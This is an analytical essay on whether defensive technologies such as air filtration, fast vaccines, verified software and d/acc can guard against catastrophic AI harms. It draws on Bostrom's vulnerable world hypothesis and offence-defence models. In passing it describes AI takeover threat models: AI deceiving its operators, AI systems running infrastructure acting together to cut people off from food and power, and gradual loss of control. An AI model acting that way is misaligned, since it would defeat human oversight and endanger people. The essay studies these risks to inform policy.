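# Can Other Technologies Protect Against the Dangers of Advanced AI?

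## The claim and the harms it has to answer

Advanced AI usually means general-purpose systems that approach or exceed human ability across many kinds of work. Researchers, company executives and governments have warned that such systems could help people make biological weapons or break into the software that runs power grids, and that people could lose control of the systems themselves. One common reply is that these dangers are possible but other technologies will contain them. Examples include filters that clean indoor air, vaccines that become available quickly, software mathematically proven to be free of whole classes of error, and perhaps drugs or implants that sharpen human minds. "Other technologies" here means tools, including any that AI helped design, that protect people whether or not anyone has made the dangerous AI safe.

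The claim that other technologies can protect against advanced AI has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that they reduce some of the harm AI could do, which hardly anyone disputes. A hospital with backup generators, for example, gets through an attack on the grid better than one without them, whether a person or an AI wrote the attacking code. The strong form is that other technologies reduce the harm so much that AI needs little special caution. This requires the protection to be sufficient, so the strong form fails if even one route to catastrophe stays open.

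Most disputes confuse the strong and weak forms of the claim. Supporters of the strong form list past successes, which support only the weak form. Critics find a flaw in some defence, which counts against the strong form, and then write as though defence were useless.

### The exchange of 2000

The pattern is older than current AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can copy themselves. One self-copying machine can therefore become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, while the newer technologies required mainly knowledge, which put mass destruction within reach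 of small groups.

Joy considered defence and rejected it. His examples were the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned shield against Soviet missiles, and a proposal by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler for a swarm of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that such a swarm might attack the biosphere, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He concluded more generally that shields against robotics and genetic engineering would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threat. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, meaning limits on developing the most dangerous technologies and on pursuing some kinds of knowledge, and cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. One missile programme and one hypothetical machine are weak evidence for so general a conclusion.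 The molecular assemblers that Joy thought quite likely within twenty years have also not appeared.

The philosopher Max More soon replied in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish the Future* (2000). He argued that relinquishment was unworkable because six billion people would never agree to it, and urged open societies to speed up the same technologies so that they could defend themselves against less careful developers. He also accused Joy of "fear-mongering".

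Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, relied on a comparison with computer viruses. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, recalled early fears that viruses would destroy the networks they lived in. Defences had evolved instead, and he put the remaining damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks, without explaining how he reached that figure. Computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but Kurzweil thought this strengthened his case, because low stakes encourage people to release viruses and let defenders relax, whereas a lethal threat would bring a far more intense response. *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a discussion printed in the journal Partisan Review, repeats the comparison and claims that defences "have kept pace with the dangers". The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003)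 quotes Kurzweil going further and predicting that defensive technologies would grow along with the dangers.

The argument moves from the weak form of the claim to the strong one when it extends from computer viruses to engineered pathogens. A more intense response means more effort, which does not guarantee success. Deaths from a pathogen are also irreversible, unlike the loss of files that an office has backed up. Kurzweil himself never drew the strong conclusion. He wanted regulators, computer-assisted surveillance by police, and "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a ban on machines able to replicate in a natural environment.

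Later advocates of defence have often kept that mixture of building and restraint. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues name synthetic biology and AI as promising fields for a policy of trying to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes a related programme called d/acc.

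### How the harm would reach people

Arguments about AI risk concern three kinds of harm. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with AI's help. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that pursue goals their operators did not intend, and that the operators cannot stop. The third kind is slow damage with no single event that marks the loss, as when institutions hand decisions to AI or a small group gathers power that nobody can later take back. Published lists group these harms differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts by cause and adds competitive races and organisational accidents.

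When planning a defence, the means used to cause harm matter as much as the kind of harm. An air filter removes a pathogen whether a cult or a runaway AI released it, but it doesn't protect against propaganda.

Pathogens get the most attention. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the training and access to create new ones, and they expect AI assistants to multiply that number. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a drug-design system that normally penalised toxicity and made it reward toxicity instead. Within six hours, it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. These were computer designs, and making a weapon takes further skill and materials. Unlike chemicals, diseases can spread from person to person. A hundred days after scientists first detected and sequenced the omicron variant of the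 COVID-19 virus, about one in four Americans and one in two Europeans had caught it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, which is a weaker finding than that they do help.

Software is the second means. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that state attackers without AI have already cut power in Ukrainian cities and sabotaged nuclear facilities in Iran. They worry that capable models could give similar abilities to terrorist groups, which have less to fear from retaliation. The third means is physical force, chiefly autonomous weapons and automated warfare in which an accident escalates before any human can step in.

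Persuasion works on people directly. Bengio and colleagues note that in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as much as human-written content does. A campaign could use AI to tailor false messages to individual voters, and an AI system that no longer acted as its operators intended could deceive them into thinking it did.

Economic dependence is the least dramatic means and perhaps the most awkward for the claim, because it involves no attack for a filter or a software patch to block. Joy quoted a passage on it and revealed only afterwards that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. In the passage, people let machines make ever more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is too complex to run without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. In a modern version from Bernardi and colleagues, institutions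 adopt AI decision-makers to save money, find the output too hard for humans to check, and use AI auditors to check it. Bengio and colleagues list the outcome in their glossary as "passive loss of control". Kaczynski's passage also describes concentrated power, with a tiny elite that keeps control of the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour.

A runaway AI would also have to act through some such means, which is why defensive technology is relevant to loss of control. But the list may be incomplete. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could help create dangerous technologies that nobody can now imagine, and the strong form of the claim has to cover those too.

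AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* sets out the general worry that AI will speed up dangerous technologies and widen access to them. It also gives an obvious reply, that if AI supplies general mental labour, it should speed up protective work too. The reply is fair, but it is weaker against one version of the worry on the same page. Large projects have until now needed many willing workers, which has held back projects that most people find abhorrent. Vaccine research never had that difficulty in recruiting, so cheap AI labour removes a constraint only on destructive projects. AI Impacts notes that the argument doesn't show how strong that constraint was.

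### Adaptation, resilience and three places to step in

Climate policy separates cutting emissions from preparing for the warming that happens anyway. Bernardi and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI. They define "adaptation" as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which AI capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. They argue that control over the AI itself will weaken over time. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Small teams can remove the safeguards from models whose parameters are public. Restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. Bernardi and colleagues still present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, which is the weak form of the claim.

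Resilience is a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Bernardi and colleagues use the word more narrowly to mean the capacity to keep adapting by spotting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked.

Their framework traces harm through five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation can intervene at the last three. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages written for a particular victim. A criminal uses an AI model to write such messages to employees of an arms manufacturer, gets into the company's files, and sells them to a foreign state, which uses them to build the company's weapons or learn their weaknesses.

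To *avoid* the dangerous use, the company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state makes punishment likely enough to deter it. To *defend* against messages that are sent anyway, the company relies on staff training, tools that flag suspicious mail, and a rule that only a few people may open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval. To *remedy* a successful theft, the company plants false documents among the real ones in advance, and the government tries to stop engineers who know what the documents leave out from working for the buyer.

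The three steps multiply. Expected harm is roughly

(number of attempts) × (chance that an attempt succeeds) × (damage from each success).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence cuts the chance that each succeeds to a tenth, and remedy halves the damage. Together they cut expected harm to one fortieth, while the strongest measure alone would cut it only to a tenth, and this is the best thing about layered defence. The calculation assumes that the attacker does not respond by switching to another route. It also assumes that someone survives to carry out the remedy, which would not be true in the worst catastrophes.

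Most of the measures in the example are training, rules and law rather than technologies. Technology plays an even smaller part in the measures that Bernardi and colleagues suggest for gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers: limits on automation in high-stakes work, human sign-off, protection for whistleblowers, and powers for agencies to remove harmful AI systems from critical roles. A society might adapt well to that danger with very little help from new technology. However, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks in particular.

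### Changing the AI or changing the world

AI safety work changes what an AI can do, what it aims at, what it refuses, and on what terms people get access to it. Defensive technology changes the world in which the AI acts. A tool counts as defensive technology if it would still protect people when the dangerous AI stayed exactly as capable, as widespread and as badly behaved as before. An air filter passes this test, but training a chatbot to refuse questions about viruses does not. One of the defences against loss of control that Bernardi and colleagues list, research to ensure that AI systems act as people wish, also fails. It may be the most useful item on that list, but it doesn't support the case for doing without AI safety work.

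Two cases are hard to classify with this test. The first is an AI that finds flaws in software so that defenders can repair them. Bengio and colleagues write that one such AI, Google's Big Sleep, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in 2025. The repaired software passes the test because it resists attack whatever any AI does next. The AI itself is harder to classify because it is dual-use, meaning that attackers can use the same ability, and because its owners have to trust it to report what it finds and stay within the systems they gave it. The repairs therefore count as defensive technology, while keeping the AI trustworthy and away from attackers is AI safety work.

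A vaccine designed with AI counts as a technology other than AI, however much AI went into the design, because it works without a computer once people have received it. But if only a very capable model could have designed it, somebody had to build that model first, and the knowledge of biology that made the model useful for vaccines may also make it useful for pathogens. The vaccine is still a defence, but it arrives after the hazard and depends on somebody having kept the model under control until then.

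## The argument that defensive technology can prevent catastrophe

Anyone who thinks that other technologies make special caution about AI unnecessary has to believe five things:

1. AI can cause a catastrophe only through a limited set of means, such as pathogens, attacks on software or mass persuasion.
2. Each of those means has a feasible defence.
3. The defences will be in place in time.
4. An attacker, human or AI, cannot go round the defences or disable them.
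5. The defences do not create dangers comparable to the ones they remove.

If all five premises are true, AI will not cause a catastrophe. The people who come closest to making this argument do not list its premises, and most would not accept all of it.

Judging whether defences will arrive in time, and whether attackers can get round them, requires separate evidence, such as how long it takes to get a new vaccine to most of the world or how software defences have fared against people who studied them. Theory and familiar cases are more useful for judging whether the list of ways to cause a catastrophe is complete, whether each has a defence, and whether the defences are themselves safe.

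### Building the protective technologies first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks (risks of extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects), and applied it to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) restates the principle as slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks. Even if people eventually invent everything that is possible, the order matters, because a vaccine is more useful if it exists before the pathogen does. If the vaccine has to come second, a shorter gap leaves less time in which people must rely on luck.

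Sandbrink and colleagues define the policy as changing when technologies are developed relative to one another, so that some reduce the risks from others. In a chapter partly based on their work, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg argues that nothing obvious prevented people from inventing vaccines before long sea voyages began, and that if they had, the New World might have escaped its great epidemics. He also reviews past bans on technologies and finds that they tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities and few people want it, and to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight. None of the bans he reviews was completely effective.

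Sandberg also prefers to speed up protection because a project can go ahead even if only one of many groups backs it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that twenty laboratories consider a project they should all drop, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging it and going ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Bostrom, Sandberg and a colleague named this effect the unilateralist's curse, but it helps protective projects. If twenty funders each independently have a 5 per cent chance of seeing the value of a good defence, there is again about a 64 per cent chance that at least one pays for it. This helps most with research, because one funder can develop a better air filter but can't install it in every school and office.

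Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, made a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020). He thought preventing a risky technology might be too difficult, and suggested that funders give extra weight to protective research when awarding grants.

None of these authors argues that the principle makes AI safety work unnecessary. Bostrom writes that the principle cannot solve cases where protective technology is much harder to develop than destructive technology. When Sandberg applies it to AI, he mainly recommends finding ways to make AI safe before it becomes very powerful.

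### Defence without a central protector

Buterin also makes a political argument for his d/acc programme in a 2023 essay, which the physicist Michael Nielsen quotes at length in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin thinks that free and democratic government does best where defence is easy, and his favourite example is mountainous Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest side rules, or to hand power to whoever promises protection.

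In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) argues for combining defence, decentralization and acceleration by describing what happens when one is missing. Decentralized progress without defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking permanent control in the name of preventing one. Centralized defence is dangerous because central authorities can abuse their power and also make mistakes; he cites the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that COVID-19 spreads through the air. Defence without acceleration gives up the large benefits of growth, and whoever secretly cheats on a slowdown gets ahead. He concedes that slowing down has worked in some cases, including nuclear non-proliferation so far.

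Buterin comes close to stating the first two premises when he asks how an AI would take over the world. He answers that it could hack computers, create a "super-plague", or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. Against these he proposes cyber-defence, bio-defence and what he calls info-defence. To show what success would look like, he imagines a virus in 2042 that might have been five times worse than COVID-19. Most buildings already filter their air, personal air testers give warning, and an open-source vaccine recipe is weeks away. Sixty per cent of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay at home when infected, which is enough to make the outbreak shrink. Buterin gives no calculation to support this story, and nobody in it releases a second virus to get round the first response.

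He does not claim that building defences is enough on its own. In case very powerful AI arrives within a few years, he also proposes legal liability and a way to pause large computing facilities. He has since argued with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo over whether defences could hold against a superintelligent AI.

Nielsen admires the programme but thinks it leaves out how to pay for it. Safety is a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. He notes that the makers of COVID-19 vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and suggests that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. In his 2025 essay, Buterin accepts the need for new ways to fund public goods and proposes one, in which jurors compare pairs of projects and AI models extend their judgements to the rest. No one has yet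 shown that this method can pay for defences on the scale of a national health system.

### Resilience and ordinary technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour defence, but they start from a different view of AI. They compare it with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly even when the technology improves quickly.

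They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, meaning limits on who may build or obtain powerful models. They think such limits are hard to enforce and would leave many services dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw could affect all those services. They would rather put the main defences where attacks happen. A model that writes a persuasive e-mail usually lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing. An e-mail provider can scan the message and its links, so it has a better chance of catching phishing, and its scanner works just as well on messages written by people.

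This is a good argument about phishing, but it is less reassuring about harms where the first success would be catastrophic. It also assumes that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor count a free press and other democratic institutions among the sources of resilience, so technology is only part of what they recommend.

### Whether the list of means is complete

Buterin's three routes of hacking, plague and persuasion leave out other means that people worry about, such as automated weapons, although his wider programme includes physical defence. They also leave out the gradual economic dependence that Joy and Bernardi et al. described, which involves no attack.

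A comment on an online copy of Nielsen's 2025 essay *ASI existential risk* describes a more violent version, in which AI systems run ordinary robots and more and more infrastructure, then one day act together to cut people off from basic needs. The AI systems would need no new weapon, because people would already have put them in charge of food, water and electricity. People could reduce the danger by keeping human staff and manual controls, which is more a decision about how to use AI than a defensive technology.

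There may be other means of destruction that nobody has discovered. In 1954 American scientists tested Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that contained two forms of lithium. They assumed that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion and predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The lithium-7 also reacted, and the yield was 15 megatons. Both Bostrom and Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, use the test to show that excellent scientists can miss a destructive possibility in a system they are studying closely. A few years earlier, however, physicists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

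A more recent example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. Some scientists think that immune systems would fail to recognise them and that they could spread through the biosphere and cause mass extinctions. Researchers were working towards parts of mirror life out of curiosity until a group of them published a warning and publicly gave up the work. A list of dangerous technologies written a few years earlier would probably have left out mirror bacteria.

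A defender of the first premise could answer by broadening the categories. There are only so many ways to kill people, including infection, poison, violence and starvation, and "infection" covers mirror bacteria as well as influenza. Broader categories make the list more likely to be complete, but each one then needs a defence against everything in it, including threats nobody has seen. Filters trap particles whatever their chemistry, so they should catch mirror bacteria indoors, but they would not protect soil, crops or wild animals. The first premise is therefore plausible only if the categories are broad, which makes the second premise much harder to defend.

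### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck, and a technology cannot be uninvented once it has been drawn.

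Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass would have been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it. Banning nuclear physics would have made people wonder why it was banned. Confiscating the world's glass and metal would have been hopeless, and Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed.

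Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are involved. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable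 to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and defensive technology would help with them to very different degrees.

| Type and example | Cause of the devastation | What a defensive technology could do |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Mass destruction is so easy that a few willing people are enough | Help greatly, if it stops nearly every attack |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | Help if it protects each side's ability to retaliate, as missile submarines did in the Cold War |
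| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Limit the damage, or make a harmless substitute cheaper |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden flaw, such as a physics experiment that converts the planet into another form of matter | Nothing, if the first accident is final |

Engineered pathogens are the usual example of Type 1. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might produce a Type 2a vulnerability. Gradual dependence on AI looks like Type 2b, because each institution saves money by handing another decision to AI. Bostrom guesses that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into a harmful act. If he is right, the savings from automation would be more than enough to tempt institutions into depending on AI.

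For Type 1, the quality of the defence matters a great deal. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which in a world of eight billion means over 8,000 people. He estimates that halving the number would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Half as many attackers should do about half as much harm, but he is estimating the chance that total harm passes a threshold, and nobody knows how many attacks that would take.

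Suppose that 10,000 people would each attack once, and that the number of successful attacks needed for devastation is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Halving the number of attackers would prevent devastation only if it took more than 5,000 successful attacks, which has a probability of about 7.5 per cent on these assumptions. A defence that stopped 99 in every 100 attacks would still let 100 through, and would prevent devastation in only about half of the cases. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a defence that would be very successful in ordinary public health could still be too weak to support the strong form of the claim.

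Some vulnerabilities may never have a technical remedy. Bostrom considers a vulnerability closed when protective technology makes it affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, and he suggests that this may be impossible for nuclear weapons. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, no country has a defence that would stop a large nuclear attack. The world has relied instead on deterrence, treaties and the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. This is the best evidence against the second premise, because it comes from an actual technology and many governments have had strong reasons to look for a defence.

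Bostrom's general remedies are mostly institutional. They are policing that could stop almost any individual from preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. He thinks the two together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, but says he has not weighed their drawbacks.

### Nielsen's version, and some replies

Nielsen writes about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could kill most or all of humanity. In *Which Future?* he treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering now plausibly lets smaller groups cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

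Nielsen's main concern about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, is that it would find such recipes much faster. Whether the AI obeys its operators makes little difference to this argument. An obedient system would be just as dangerous in the hands of a doomsday cult, and he believes developers cannot keep safeguards on every copy.

He is nevertheless one of the better advocates of defence. He points out that societies limit the danger of fire by making buildings and materials safer, installing alarms and paying for fire brigades, rather than by making matches safe. In 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety. He thinks societies could protect buildings against pathogens in a similar way if biological disasters became common or severe enough. High-containment biological laboratory space costs no more than a small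 multiple of the price of ordinary property in San Francisco. But the comparison with fire favours his case, because fire is ancient and familiar, and one building can burn down without endangering people on another continent. Most fires are also not designed by someone who knows the safety measures and can plan around them.

A common reply to Nielsen is that threats and safeguards develop together. After people noticed the hole in the ozone layer, for example, countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals responsible. d/acc relies on the same process. Nielsen accepts that this process has worked for thousands of innovations and expects it to keep working in the short term. But he objects that institutions need time to respond, and they might not have it if capabilities jump suddenly. Such jumps can be hard to foresee, even for people with scientific training.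 In the 1940s Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen concludes that d/acc makes good sense if there are no recipes for ruin, but that if they do exist, the only sensible policy may be to remain ignorant of them.

That policy depends on people having some choice about what they discover. Nielsen thinks they do, because the number of possible technologies is so large that people will never invent most of them. Sandberg agrees that people have some choice, even though he takes seriously the idea that every important capability will arrive eventually. If they are right, restraint in some areas of research might prevent a catastrophe that no defence could stop. Their view supports caution, so it doesn't help the claim that caution is unnecessary.

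Two commenters on *ASI existential risk* respond that AI itself could provide the protection. One argues that a carefully designed AI could foresee dangerous technologies and refuse to develop them, much as scientists foresaw the risks of mirror life. The other argues that imperfect defences only delay catastrophe, and that an AI with the right aims could provide stable protection that human institutions can't. Both replies make AI safety work central again. They also assume that the people who control the most capable systems would want such an AI, which Nielsen doubts.

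No one has shown that a recipe for ruin exists, and the alternative histories in Bostrom's paper are only thought experiments. This uncertainty still counts against the strong form of the claim, which is true only if there is a feasible defence against every means of catastrophe. A reasonable chance that even one means has no such defence is enough to make a case for caution.

### Defence in every domain

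Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, made the related objection in 2025 that defences would have to work in every relevant domain. Excellent protection against computer attacks would not be enough if an engineered pathogen could still kill most people.

The objection has force even when each defence is good. Suppose there are five domains, and the defence in each has a 90 per cent chance of holding for a generation. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If each defence has a 99 per cent chance, the probability rises to about 95 per cent.

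These numbers are invented, and independence is a strong assumption. A rich and well-governed society would probably be good at several kinds of defence, which would raise the chance that all of them succeed. Failure in one domain also need not be catastrophic. For example, a successful cyberattack on a power grid does far less damage if engineers can restart the grid by hand. The objection therefore applies most strongly to domains where a failure could cause a catastrophe on its own. Pathogens are the clearest example, while persuasion is a weaker one because false messages kill people mainly through the actions they lead someone to take.

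### Defences that create their own dangers

The fifth premise is difficult because, as Nielsen argues, any deep enough understanding of reality is dual-use. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Similarly, a gene therapy may need a virus that infects human cells and evades the immune system, and someone who learns to control these properties to heal patients also learns something useful for making a pathogen.

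The problem is less serious for some defences. Quantum-safe encryption is Sandberg's clear example of a protective technology that people are racing to put in place before the threat arrives. Powerful quantum computers could break nearly all the codes now in use, so governments and companies are introducing codes that should resist them. Publishing the design of such a code gives nobody a new way to break into a computer. Criminals can use it to hide their messages, but they can already do that with present codes, so the replacement mostly preserves the existing situation.

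The case for transmissible vaccines is much less clear. These are modified viruses that would spread through wild animals and immunise them against diseases that might infect people. They could be cheap and could reach animals that vets could not catch. But using them means releasing an engineered virus that spreads, and the skills needed to make one could help someone make a harmful virus. Sandberg suggests delivering the vaccines without viruses, or using viruses whose modifications do not pass to the next generation. Both would give up some or all of the self-spreading that made the idea attractive.

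A useful test of a defensive technology is to ask how much an enemy would gain from a complete description of it. An enemy would learn very little of use from a description of quantum-safe encryption or an air filter, but could gain a great deal from a description of a transmissible vaccine. The test doesn't settle every question about which technologies count as defensive. Nielsen points out that a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine, although this wouldn't make the vaccine a weapon, and that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive.

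Surveillance is harder still, because it can be used harmfully without any change to the technology. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can send the police or a drone. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, watching everybody would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Building the system would take years, but a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, so he considers having it ready in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He also says it could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide.

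Buterin cites this proposal as an extreme example of central control. In his 2023 essay, he feared that automated surveillance would let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control an entire country. Permanent concentration of power is one of the harms the defences were supposed to prevent. The Panopticon would also need a trustworthy AI to interpret the recordings.

Nielsen points out that less intrusive surveillance is already an important part of many successful defences, including those in fire safety, aviation, biosafety and nuclear safety. He wants systems that limit the watchers by design, so that people don't have to trust whoever runs them. One idea is encryption that lets a computer check an order for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences without revealing the order. Another would let nuclear inspectors confirm that a warhead is genuine without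 learning how it works. Nielsen calls such ideas promising, but doesn't think anyone yet knows how to build surveillance that provides enough safety in general without giving the watchers dangerous power.

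## Whether attack or defence gains more from progress

The danger from a dual-use tool, such as an AI that finds software flaws, depends partly on the offence-defence balance, or how easy attack is compared with defence. Scholars of war first used the idea to describe how hard it was to capture an opponent's territory, and later writers extended it to computer attacks and other conflicts. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, stress that there is a separate balance for each objective, form of conflict and set of opponents. The statement that AI favours attack therefore means little until somebody specifies who is attacking whom, how, and for what purpose.

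### What people mean by the balance

The most common measure is relative cost. In an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, so the balance is 3 to 1. Other writers measure how likely an attack is to succeed at a fixed level of spending, for instance when both sides have the same resources. People outside the field often think instead of how much damage attackers do once both sides have adjusted their spending and behaviour. An economist would call this damage in equilibrium.

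Relative cost, the chance of success and damage can move in different directions. Machine guns and barbed wire made it much harder to capture territory in the First World War, so defence had the advantage in relative cost, yet the war killed millions of people. The strong form of the claim that other technologies can protect against advanced AI is that no catastrophe will happen. That is a claim about damage, while most of the mathematics deals with relative cost and the chance of success.

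### Why growing investment can favour attack first and defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Success might mean the area of land captured or the number of secret software flaws discovered. A fixed ratio such as 3 to 1 implies that if $3 million just offsets $1 million, $6 million just offsets $2 million. They drop the assumption of a fixed ratio and ask how the balance changes as both sides invest more.

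They measure relative cost as the defender's investment, D, divided by the smallest attacker's investment, A, that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. They also measure the success an attacker can expect when the defender invests a fixed multiple of what the attacker invests. A higher value on either measure means attack is easier. In both cases they model in detail, the values rise at first as investment grows, then fall.

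In a ground invasion, for example, the defender has to hold a front without knowing where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker chooses a few points and concentrates as many troops as can usefully fight there. Because defenders have cover, the attacker must outnumber them at any point to break through, traditionally by three to one as a rule of thumb.

For their charts, Garfinkel and Dafoe use ten points, a required ratio of two attacking units to each defending unit, and a limit of one unit per side at each point. If each side has one unit, the defender places a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. If each side has two units, the attacker gets 1.2 through, and with four each it gets 0.8 through. With five each it gets nothing through, because the defender has half a unit at every point,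 enough to stop the one unit the attacker can send there.

France's Maginot Line shows why gaps in a defence matter. It did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and the German invasion of 1940 took advantage of this. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much, since a wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it.

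### A hundred software flaws

The other case concerns zero-days, which are flaws that a program's developers and users do not yet know about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four of them. An attacker acquires a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has N flaws, each side searches at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw, the attacker can expect

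A × (N − D) / N

zero-days, as long as neither side's effort exceeds N.

As a simplified example of this pattern, with invented numbers, suppose that a system has 100 flaws and that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The probability that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is p(1 − p), so the expected number of flaws known only to the attacker is 100p(1 − p).

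| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | about 1 | about 63% |
| 99.9% | about 0.1 | about 10% |

When attackers and defenders each find only a small share of the flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so better tools mostly give attackers more flaws to exploit. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, further improvement helps defenders, because attackers find fewer flaws that defenders have missed.

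Relative cost follows the same curve. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, if the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, an attacker needs to find only two to expect one zero-day, so the defender has spent 25 times as much. If the defender has found 90, the attacker must find ten. If the defender has found 99, the attacker must find all 100, and the two sides spend about the same.

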